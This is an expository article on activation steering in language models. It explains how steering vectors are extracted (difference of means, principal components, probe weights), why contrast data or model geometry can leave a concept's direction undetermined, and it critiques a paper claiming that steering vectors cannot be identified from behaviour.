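# Steering language models when a concept has no single well-determined direction

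## What does it mean to steer a model along a concept direction?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. To make a model's prose more formal, for example, a user computes a list of numbers that represents formality, called a steering vector, and adds it to the model's internal state as the model writes. The method needs only some example texts and one addition per token, so researchers use it both to control models and to test ideas about how models store concepts. EasySteer, a steering toolkit built by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), includes ready-made vectors for eight kinds of use, among them safety, truthfulness, sentiment and writing style.

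### Activations and the steering rule

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the step from one activation to another is an arrow with a direction and a length.

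Each layer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to that activation. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If someone adds a vector at layer 16, it stays in the total for all later layers to use, unless one of them happens to add something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

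The steering rule is a single addition:

new activation = old activation + steering strength × steering vector

or, in symbols, h′ = h + αv. The vector v is fixed, and usually the user adds it at every token the model generates. A positive strength α pushes towards the concept and a negative one pushes away from it. With a formality vector and α = 0, the model writes as it always does; with a moderate positive α, a reply that would have opened with "hey" should open with "Good afternoon". Too large an α produces repetitive or incoherent text.

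Where the vector is added also matters. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested different layers of Llama-7B-Chat and four sites within a layer. Steering tended to work best on the residual stream, and its effect rose until about the 13th layer and then fell. Most experiments in this field therefore steer near the middle of the model.

### From contrast pairs to a vector

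Researchers usually compute v from contrast pairs, which are matched texts where one shows the concept and the other does not. For formality, a pair might be "I would be grateful if you could send the report" and "can u send me that report". For a behaviour such as preferring a reward now to a larger one later, researchers often start from a multiple-choice question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes how to append the answer that matches the behaviour to one copy of the question and the opposite answer to another, then record the model's activations on both. The two texts are identical except for the answer, so the difference between their activations should mostly reflect the behaviour.

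In practice the pairs are often poorly matched. They can also differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format or task framing (*AutoLexSteer*, 2026), and any of these differences can end up in the vector.

For pair i, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations on the two texts, and dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ is their difference. An extraction method turns N such pairs into one vector. Three such methods are in common use.

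**Difference in means (DiffMean)** averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

This equals the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, call it the de facto standard. Im and Li prove that, of all single shifts v, it gives the smallest average squared distance between hᵢ⁻ + v and hᵢ⁺. (The gradient of that average is zero only where v equals the mean of the dᵢ.) The theorem concerns the fit to recorded activations and doesn't guarantee anything about the text the model then writes.

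**The first principal component of the differences** is the direction along which the differences vary most:

v = the unit vector u that maximises (1/N) Σ (u · (dᵢ − d̄))²

where d̄ is the mean difference. The hope is that some pairs contrast more sharply than others, so that the largest spread among the differences lies along the concept. Im and Li show how this can go wrong with an idealised dataset in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector v\*. DiffMean recovers v\* perfectly. The principal component does not exist, because identical differences have no variance. Even on ordinary data the method leaves the sign open, since u and −u capture the same variance; Xu and colleagues pick the sign that gives the texts with the concept the higher average score. A common variant takes the first principal component of the activations themselves, with both sides of the pairs pooled.

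**Probe weights** come from a linear classifier that someone trains to tell the two sides apart:

P(concept | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and the user then takes v = w. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a DiffMean vector and a set of probe weights are different mathematical objects, although both are lists of 4,096 numbers. DiffMean is a displacement in activation space, while probe weights are a rule for computing one number from an activation. If the activations are rescaled so that their first coordinate doubles, the first entry of the DiffMean vector also doubles, but the first probe weight halves to keep the probe's output the same. Using w as a direction to move in therefore assumes that the model's own coordinates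 have the right geometry, and practitioners tend to leave this assumption unstated.

The three vectors also differ in length. A principal component has length 1 by construction, while DiffMean's length is the distance between the two averages. On texts about corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), Im and Li found that DiffMean and the probe pointed in similar directions but the probe's vector was much shorter. The same α therefore changes the model's activations less with the probe's vector, so a fair comparison has to rescale the vectors or tune α separately for each.

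Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label the dictionary's entries by the texts that activate them, and a user can steer with any entry whose label fits the concept. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports steering formality this way in nine languages, with strengths from −150 to 100. Negative strengths make the text more formal because the chosen entries represent informal language, so strength values are evidently hard to interpret outside the study that uses them.

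### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering with a fixed vector makes sense if a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that the differences between matched items, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along one line. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. With careful definitions and a particular way of measuring angles, the three are versions of one another.

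Their definitions also explain why so many people expect a concept to have a single direction. If a concept has a linear representation in this sense, the representation is "unique up to positive scaling", meaning that only its length can vary. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on a related result that all directions that raise a concept's probability are parallel if the model has learned the correct odds for the concept against its complement. On this view, there is one formality direction, the contrast pairs are noisy evidence about it, and the extraction methods are competing ways to estimate it.

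The uniqueness argument depends on ideal pairs of prompts, which change the target concept and no other concept that could vary independently of it. Park and colleagues concede that such pairs are hard to find. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proofs also apply only to the model's last layer. Steering mostly happens in the middle layers.

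Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. The strong version is false, because language models place the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. By December 2025, Lee and colleagues had counted 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from that year. A substantial share invoke the hypothesis mainly to justify linear tools such as probes, SAEs and steering vectors. Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for a single model, layer, feature and dataset, and then testing it. That seems right for steering too. The general success of steering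 does not establish, for example, that formality is a direction in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, so that claim needs its own test.

### Comparing two directions

To check whether two vectors point the same way, researchers compute their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, unlike in two dimensions, where their cosine similarity is often far from 0.

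We can derive the size of the effect by rotating the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector after scaling that vector to length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for d = 4,096. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this standard deviation as a baseline for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, where any cosine above 0.06 is more than three standard deviations from 0.

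A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, but the two vectors are still far from aligned. The square of the cosine is the share of either vector's squared length that lies along the other, which here is 9%, and the remaining 91% is at right angles to it.

| Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 89° | 0.02% |
| 0.06 | 87° | 0.36% |
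| 0.3 | 73° | 9% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% |

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) measured how closely two estimates of the same steering vector agree by computing each vector twice, from random halves of its pairs. For most vectors, the two estimates had a cosine of at least 0.91, but for some image vectors for emotions and spatial relations, the cosine was only 0.45 to 0.84.

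The 0.016 figure assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but activations are far from evenly spread. In UniAR, a model that handles both text and images, two random text activations from the middle layers have an average cosine of 0.75, because they all lie in a narrow cone around a shared average. Taking differences removes the shared part, which is one good reason to build steering vectors that way, but the resulting vectors are still unevenly spread. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes an analysis of steering vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in which a single principal component accounted for 18.4% of the variance. For 500 random directions, the figure would be well under 1%. Vectors for unrelated concepts can therefore have cosines of 0.1 or 0.2 merely because they lie partly along the same axis, so a cosine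 of 0.3 is weaker evidence of shared meaning than 19 standard deviations would suggest.

### Two vectors for one concept

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested formality, among other concepts. They wrote 50 contrast pairs, recorded activations at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, and extracted one vector by DiffMean and another as the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.198, an angle of about 79 degrees. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it was 0.144.

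If formality has one direction in each model, at least one of the model's two vectors points 39 degrees or more away from it, so at least 40% of that vector's squared length comes from something other than formality. Neither computation failed, and both vectors came from the same 50 pairs. The user therefore has two candidates for v, but the steering rule takes only one. Risk-taking presents a similar problem. Kocielnik and colleagues built vectors for it in nine ways, and those that changed how a model described itself were nearly at right angles to those that changed its choices. The causes lie partly in the data and partly in the model.

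## When do the data fail to fix a concept's direction?

A set of contrast pairs can fail to determine a concept's direction. There may be too few pairs, so that chance differences between the texts end up in the vector. Two directions may have almost the same variance, so a method that ranks directions by variance cannot reliably rank one above the other. Or the target concept may vary together with another concept, so no pair isolates either one. The model, rather than the data, can also leave the direction undetermined, because its output may respond in the same way to many different vectors, however precisely we estimate each one.

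### Too few examples

DiffMean is an average, so it has the same kind of sampling error as an opinion poll. Let μ be the mean difference that an unlimited supply of pairs would give. Let S be the covariance matrix of the individual differences, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each two coordinates vary together. With N independent pairs, DiffMean misses μ by a random error whose expected squared length is tr(S)/N, where tr(S) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. Unless a few directions dominate S, this error is almost perpendicular to μ in a space of thousands of dimensions, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

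cos(v, μ) ≈ 1 / √(1 + r/N), with r = tr(S) / |μ|²

The ratio r measures how widely the pairs scatter compared with the size of their mean. If r is 31, for example, the direction estimated from 50 pairs has a cosine of about 0.79 with μ. The cosine rises to about 0.87 with 100 pairs and 0.97 with 500.

That value of r is realistic. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun computed a DiffMean vector for each of 36 behaviours from 500 pairs, at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun then compared each vector with DiffMean vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most behaviours, the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These cosines are slightly inflated because the 500 pairs include each subset. If we correct for this overlap, a cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to r ≈ 31 and to a cosine of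 0.87 with μ.

Venkatesh and Kurapath used only 50 pairs for formality, and their two formality vectors had a cosine of 0.198. At r = 31, two DiffMean vectors from separate sets of 50 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.62. Having too few pairs therefore probably doesn't fully explain the lower cosine, unless formality is much noisier than Braun's behaviours.

Small samples are a bigger problem for probes. Suppose a vector u is at right angles to every activation h in the training set. Then (w + u) · h = w · h, so adding u to the probe weights w changes no prediction on the training data. Fifty pairs supply 100 activations, which span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, so u can be any vector in a space of at least 3,996 dimensions. The training data don't determine which of these solutions the probe ends up with. The training procedure does, typically through a penalty on long weight vectors,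 and the result can change with the penalty, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied this variation by training 1,000 probes for each concept, such as "bird". GPT-4o wrote 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that did not, and they trained each probe on a random sample of 1,000 of each. They considered the variation between the resulting vectors large enough to replace the single vector with a probability distribution over vectors. Even a sample of 2,000 texts is smaller than the number of coordinates in an activation, which ranges from 3,072 to 5,120 in the three models they tested.

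This kind of resampling measures only the effect of chance. If nearly all the bird descriptions in the pool mention flying, all 1,000 probes may point in nearly the same direction, one that is partly about flight.

### Near-equal variances

Methods based on principal components have an additional weakness, which depends on the variances themselves. The principal directions of a set of activations are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues. A sample gives only an estimate of that matrix, and the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far the error can turn a principal direction. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) prove in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the limit is

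sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

Here θ is the angle between the estimated direction and the true one. E is the error in the covariance matrix, and ‖E‖ is the largest error it causes in the variance along any direction. The gap is the difference between the variance along the direction in question and the nearest other variance. So the direction can turn by roughly ‖E‖ divided by the gap. The usual statement of the theorem defines the gap using both true and estimated variances, but the version by Yu and colleagues uses only the true ones. They also give an example in which the rotation is half the limit, so the limit is not wildly pessimistic.

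A two-dimensional example shows how much the gap matters. Suppose the true variances are 1.00 along the first axis and 0.95 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The sample happens to show a small covariance of 0.05 between them. For a covariance matrix with variances a and b and covariance e, the leading direction lies at an angle

θ = ½ arctan(2e / (a − b))

from the first axis. With a − b = 0.05 and e = 0.05, this is ½ arctan(2), or 31.7°. If the second variance is 0.20 instead, the same error turns the leading direction by ½ arctan(0.125), which is only 3.6°. The Davis–Kahan limit is 7.2° in the second case. In the first case the right-hand side equals 2, and since no sine exceeds 1, the theorem rules out no rotation at all.

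A cloud of points with variances of 1.00 and 0.95 along its two axes is nearly round, and a round cloud has no longest axis. The variance along the diagonal between the axes is 0.975, just 2.5% below the maximum. The data are near-degenerate, meaning that every direction in the plane fits them almost as well as the best one.

More data reduces the rotation, but slowly. According to *Anchoring the Eigengap* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, the error in the covariance matrix scales as √(D/N) for D dimensions and N examples. The rotation then scales as 1/(gap × √N). The gap of 0.05 is 16 times narrower than the gap of 0.80, so reaching the same precision takes 16² = 256 times as many examples, or 12,800 pairs instead of 50. If the two variances are exactly equal, there is no leading direction, however large the sample.

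The plane that contains both directions is much more stable. An error that only mixes the two coordinates rotates directions within the plane but doesn't move the plane itself. If all the remaining variances are at most 0.05, the gap between the plane and everything else is at least 0.90. By Yu and colleagues' version of the theorem for whole subspaces, any error with ‖E‖ = 0.05, even one that involves the other dimensions, then tilts the plane by at most about 9°. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) emphasises that it doesn't matter whether noise or a weaker signal lies on the far side of the gap. The width of the gap does matter, because with a third variance of 0.90 the plane would also be unstable, and only the three-dimensional space would be stable.

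Equal variances are not just a textbook curiosity. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show how they arise from ordinary word statistics. They start from WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of other things (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal). Words that are fewer steps apart in this hierarchy appear near each other in text more often, and the strength of the association falls off roughly as

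f(x) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235x)

for words x steps apart. Consider a small tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, and so are "flower" and "tree". The eigenvalue for either split is f(0) − f(2) = 1.80, so the gap between them is exactly zero. A principal component in that plane can be any mixture of bird-versus-fish and flower-versus-tree, and which mixture appears in practice depends on small irregularities in the text.

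The seven eigenvalues for this tree, computed from the fitted curve, are 3.47, 2.71, 1.80, 1.80, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. The eigenvalue for the split between plants and animals, 2.71, is well separated from the others. But the eigenvalue of 1.73, whose direction contrasts general words with specific ones, is very close to the pair at 1.80. Even the plane spanned by that pair is therefore poorly determined, and a careful user would have to keep all three dimensions together.

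Because of these ties, Nava and Wyart compare whole subspaces when they test the theory. For trees of 15 words, they measure how much the top k directions in the data overlap with the top k that the theory predicts. The overlap is well above that for randomly shuffled words, both in word2vec, an older system that assigns one vector to each word, and in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B. The hierarchy is therefore present in the data, although many of the single directions within it are arbitrary. The test covers only fixed word vectors, and activations in a model's middle layers could be arranged differently.

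DiffMean avoids this problem because it uses the labels. It subtracts the average for fish texts from the average for bird texts, which gives the bird–fish direction however close the variances are. Near-equal variances matter for methods that choose a direction by its variance and for anyone who interprets principal components one at a time.

### A stable direction that is the wrong one

A wide gap makes the leading direction stable, but that direction may still not be the concept's. Even in Im and Li's idealised dataset, where every pair differs by the same vector v\*, the pooled activations may vary most along a different direction.

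We can work out exactly when it does. Let S₀ be the covariance matrix of the activations without the concept. Half of the pooled points have moved by v\* relative to the other half, so the pooled covariance matrix is

S₀ + ¼ v\*v\*ᵀ

The shift adds |v\*|²/4 to the variance along v\* and nothing at right angles to it. When v\* is already a principal direction of S₀, with variance t², it becomes the first principal component only if t² + |v\*|²/4 is greater than the variance in every other direction.

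A shift of length 1 and t² = 0.70 give a total variance of 0.95 along v\*. If the texts also differ in topic, and topic has a variance of 1.00 at right angles to v\*, then the first principal component is topic. These are the same variances as in the earlier example, so a sampling error of 0.05 turns the vector 31.7° away from topic and leaves it 58.3° from v\*. A larger sample makes the result worse because, as the error shrinks, the vector approaches topic, which is at 90° to the concept the user wanted.

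The same thing can happen when the method uses differences between paired activations, even though subtracting removes any topic the two texts share. If some pairs differ more in length than others, and all differ about equally in formality, length produces the greatest variance among the differences. Im and Li found a similar pattern in real activations for corrigibility, where the direction separating the two sides of the pairs was nearly perpendicular to the principal-component vector.

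### Concepts that vary together

DiffMean has its own blind spot. Suppose a model represents formality along a vector a and text length along a vector b, and the formal texts in a dataset are also longer. DiffMean then estimates

v = a + k b

where k depends on how much longer the formal texts are. More pairs of the same kind give a more precise estimate of a + k b and never of a. If length and formality always change together, no extraction method can separate them, because the data fit any division of the sum equally well. Park and colleagues give the example of a collection in which French texts are disproportionately about men: a probe for French can pick up gender too, since gender helps it predict the label.

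The remedy is to vary the data. Pairs of equal length would remove b from the difference, and so would a set in which the formal text is longer half the time and shorter half the time. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyzes the general problem mathematically, for data from several "environments", such as different collections of text, in which the unwanted correlation takes different values. The aim is to find the subspace that behaves the same way in all of them. If the environments are too similar, many wrong subspaces meet this criterion almost as well as the right one. Once the environments are diverse enough, only subspaces close to the right one meet it, and the best achievable error then depends on the total number of examples and on k(d − k), the number of quantities needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. For a single direction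 in 4,096 dimensions, that number is 4,095.

When two concepts are strongly but not perfectly correlated, DiffMean and probes respond very differently. The standard formula for a classifier between two groups with the same covariance matrix S, known as linear discriminant analysis, is

w = S⁻¹ (mean with the concept − mean without it)

Braun notes that this direction matches DiffMean if S is spherical, meaning that the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise, the inverse covariance generally rotates it away from DiffMean.

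Suppose one coordinate represents formality and another represents length. Within both the formal and the informal texts, each coordinate has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. The mean difference between formal and informal texts is (1, 0.80) in one dataset and (1, 0.95) in another. The angles below are measured from the formality axis.

| Mean difference | DiffMean's angle | Classifier direction | Classifier's angle |
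|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.80) | 38.66° | (0.28, −0.10) | −19.65° |
| (1, 0.95) | 43.53° | (0.145, 0.05) | 19.03° |
| Change | 4.87° | | 38.68° |

DiffMean turns by 4.9° and the classifier direction by 38.7°. The classifier's second weight even changes sign, so greater length counts against formality with the first dataset and in favour of it with the second.

This happens because formality and length mostly rise together, so the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and only 0.1 along the diagonal (1, −1). Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides the mean difference by these variances, so a change along the narrow diagonal counts 19 times as much as an equal change along the wide one. Chance alone can easily produce such a change. With 18 independent texts in each group, the gap between the two coordinates of the mean difference has a standard error of 0.15, which equals the distance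 between the two datasets in the table.

A larger sample makes the classifier direction more stable, unless the correlation is exactly 1, because S then has no inverse. But even with unlimited data, the classifier direction and DiffMean remain far apart, with an angle of 58° between them for the first dataset.

### Detecting a concept and writing it

Both vectors can be correct despite such a disagreement, because they serve different purposes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why for recordings of brain activity. In its terms, a filter is a vector that extracts a signal from the recordings, and a pattern is a vector that describes how the signal appears in them. In a language model, a filter is a direction for detecting a concept, and a pattern is a direction for adding it to the activations.

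In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records the heartbeat alone. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal never reaches the second sensor. Imitating the signal therefore means raising the first reading and leaving the second unchanged, whereas adding the filter would also lower the second.

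In another of their examples, the means of two groups differ only in the first channel, and the two channels are negatively correlated. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). It gives the larger weight to the second channel, which carries no information about the group but helps cancel noise in the first. The classifier's output correlates at 0.92 with the true group, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second alone. However, the classifier's weights (the filter) point 63° away from the difference between the group means (the pattern).

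Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single signal, a filter w can be converted into its pattern a by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data:

a ∝ Σw

For the discriminant classifier, this conversion gives back DiffMean, because S × S⁻¹ × (mean difference) is the mean difference. Converting both classifier vectors into patterns therefore reduces the 38.7° swing in the example above to 4.9°. This step is worth considering for anyone steering with probe weights, but it does not remove a correlated concept. The pattern for the first dataset is still (1, 0.80), so steering with it changes length along with formality.

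The distinction also clarifies what happens to a probe during training. Im and Li show that if the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent gives

w = (η / 4N) (Σ hᵢ⁺ − Σ hᵢ⁻)

where η is the learning rate. This is DiffMean's direction exactly. They warn that later steps can move the weights far from it, especially with few examples. In their idealised dataset we can say where the weights are heading. Both groups have the covariance matrix S₀, and if the activations also follow a normal distribution, the best possible probe is proportional to S₀⁻¹v\*. Training therefore starts at the writing direction and moves towards the detecting direction. With the covariance matrix of the formality example and v\* = (1, 0.80), a fully trained probe ends up 58° from the true shift, even though every pair differs by precisely that shift.

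This analysis favours DiffMean for steering, but it assumes that one shift is right for every text, whereas in real data the best shift varies. Im and Li's own tests of seven behaviours in a Llama chat model gave mixed support. On multiple-choice questions, DiffMean beat the probe and both principal-component methods for all seven. On open-ended questions, DiffMean came first for four and the probe for the other three. The multiple-choice comparison also partly reflects vector length, because those tests allowed strengths only up to 3, which may have been too little for the probe's much shorter vector.

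Park and colleagues derive the distinction between detecting and writing directions from how a language model computes its output. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the last-layer activation with a fixed output vector for that token. The difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" is a detecting direction for gender, because its dot product with an activation gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". A writing direction for gender has to raise these log-odds without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. It must therefore be at right angles to the detecting directions for those other concepts, but it need not be parallel to the detecting direction for gender.

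In two dimensions, suppose the detecting direction is (1, 0) for gender and (0.8, 0.6) for language. The only writing directions for gender that leave language unchanged are multiples of (0.6, −0.8), which is 53° from gender's detecting direction. They are perpendicular to language's detecting direction, just as the signal's pattern (1, 0) in the heartbeat example is perpendicular to the heartbeat's filter (0, 1). DiffMean gives a clean writing direction if the contrast pairs hold the other concepts constant. Otherwise, writing along its direction also changes those concepts.

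Park and colleagues also show that training doesn't fully determine the angles between concept directions. Suppose we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every last-layer activation by the transpose of A's inverse. The dot products between the two stay the same, so the model's predictions do too. But the angles can change. If A sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1), two perpendicular concept directions along these axes become a pair with a cosine of 0.71. Which representations count as the same is therefore a matter of definition, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ on this point.

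To choose among the possible geometries, Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which independent concepts are perpendicular. Their version is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors for the whole vocabulary. In this geometry, a concept's detecting and writing directions coincide. The formula rests on the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two independent concepts are unrelated. Even then one scaling factor per dimension remains free, and the formula simply sets all of them to 1. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on an online forum, reports that the right angles this approach yields for categories and hierarchies of concepts appear practically everywhere, including places where they should not. Finding perpendicular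 concepts with this inner product is therefore weak evidence that it captures their meaning.

A low cosine between a probe's direction and the DiffMean direction can come from sampling error, a correlated concept, or the difference between detecting a concept and writing it into the activations, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | What the data still determine | Does more data help? |
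|---|---|---|
| Too few pairs | DiffMean's direction, to within an error that shrinks as 1/√N | Yes |
| Near-equal variances | The subspace that contains the directions, if a wide gap separates it from the rest | Slowly: the number of examples needed grows as 1/gap². Labels help at once |
| Another direction has more variance than the concept | That other direction | No: a principal component settles more firmly on the wrong direction |
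| Concepts that usually vary together | A mixture of the concepts (DiffMean) and, with enough examples, a direction for detecting the target (probe) | More of the same data steadies both vectors but does not remove the mixture from DiffMean |
| Concepts that always vary together | Only their combined effect | Only if the new pairs vary one concept without the other |

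## Does the model's behaviour single out one direction?

If the contrast pairs leave several candidate vectors, a user can try each one and keep whichever makes the text most formal. This works only if the candidates have different effects. But Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that, to a first approximation, infinitely many vectors have exactly the same effect on a model's output. They also report that adding a random vector to the steering vector made almost no difference to the text in their tests. The proof is sound but covers less than it seems to, and the test results have a more mundane explanation.

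### Directions the output ignores

A model's score for a possible next token is called a logit. Let o(h) be the list of logits that the model computes from an activation h in a middle layer. For a small enough push,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry gives the rate at which one logit rises with one coordinate, so Jv lists the change in every logit per unit of steering strength.

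The null space of J contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. If we add such a vector to the steering vector, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the predicted logits stay the same at every strength. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, which is why there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. If J has rank r, meaning that the output responds to r independent directions, the null space has d − r dimensions.

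Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate this with activations that have three coordinates, where the output depends only on the first two. The vectors (3, 4, 0), (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, −12) then all have the same effect. The cosine similarity is 0.38 between the first vector and each of the others, and −0.70 between the second and third. Vectors with the same effect can therefore point in largely opposite directions. More behavioural tests can't distinguish them, because every test measures Jv, and the null-space part of v contributes nothing to Jv.

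It is less clear how much of this carries over to a real model. The Jacobian of Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so it could have full rank, and the exact null space would then contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely instead on the effective rank, which counts only the directions whose effect exceeds some small fraction of the strongest one, such as one ten-thousandth. But the output still responds weakly to the remaining directions. If it responds to some direction a thousand times less than to v, adding a vector of v's length along that direction barely changes the output, but adding one a thousand times as long changes it as much as v does. The family of equivalent vectors is therefore large but bounded, rather than infinite.

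The Jacobian also changes from text to text, so a part added to a fixed steering vector must be null for all of them. This can fail at the last layer. Just before computing the logits, Llama rescales each activation to a standard length, so making the activation 10% longer changes practically nothing. The activation's own direction is therefore a null direction for that text. A second text has a different activation, so its null direction of this kind is different too, and no vector lies along both. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that texts share most of their null directions because the model's weights determine them. This is plausible for directions that all later layers ignore, but someone would have to measure how many there are.

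The proof uses a linear approximation whose error grows with the square of the steering strength, so the approximation may be inaccurate when steering is strong enough to visibly change the text.

### Tests with random vectors

To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed DiffMean vectors for formality and other traits in the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They then drew a random vector and removed its component along the steering vector v to get v⊥. The models replied to new prompts while steered with v and with v + v⊥, and a simple program scored each reply for the trait based on typical words and stylistic features such as sentence length.

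They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores. They counted any value below 0.2 as negligible. At d = 0.1, a random reply from the higher-scoring set outscores a random reply from the other only 53% of the time.

In one version of the paper, which covers five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), the average d was 0.119 for one model and 0.131 for the other. In a version with three traits (formality, politeness and humour), the figures were 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared DiffMean with the first principal component, and found cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 across traits and models, yet d stayed below 0.27. They conclude that one cannot identify a steering vector from behaviour.

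A simpler reason to expect such results is that a trait score is a single number, so its Jacobian has only one row, g. For small pushes, steering changes the score by α(g · v), so vectors perpendicular to g do not change it. In Llama, those vectors span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. This would be true even if the model's output responded strongly to every direction.

Suppose v has a cosine of 0.3 with g. A random vector of the same length typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with g, positive or negative. Adding it to v turns the vector by 45° and makes it 41% longer, but changes its effect on the score by only about 5%. In high dimensions, random additions should therefore hardly affect a trait score.

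The added vector in the main test may also have been much shorter than this. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe drawing it from the unit sphere and scaling it so that v + v⊥ has about the same length as v. But v⊥ is perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras' theorem

|v + v⊥|² = |v|² + |v⊥|²

and the sum can keep v's length only if v⊥ is short. If the length grows by at most 5%, the direction turns by at most 18°. If v has length 10 and v⊥ has length 1, it turns by less than 6°. Two vectors 6° apart should behave alike under any theory.

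### Did steering change the scores at all?

Two vectors also look equivalent if neither has any effect. The three-trait version of the paper helps check for this because it includes replies written with v⊥ alone. These scored between 95.6% and 101.5% as high as replies written with the real steering vector.

This contradicts Venkatesh and Kurapath's theory, although they count it as further evidence of equivalence. If v⊥ lay in the null space, steering with it alone would have no effect. Either almost any random direction makes a model more formal, more polite and funnier, or the replies would have scored about as high without steering. The second explanation is much more likely, and other numbers in the paper support it. When they varied the steering strength from 0 to 2, the formality scores for v and v + v⊥ never differed by more than about 0.02, which they describe as less than 2.5%.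 That implies scores of around 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. Both models are instruction-tuned, and such models tend to write fairly formally anyway, so steering had little room to raise the scores.

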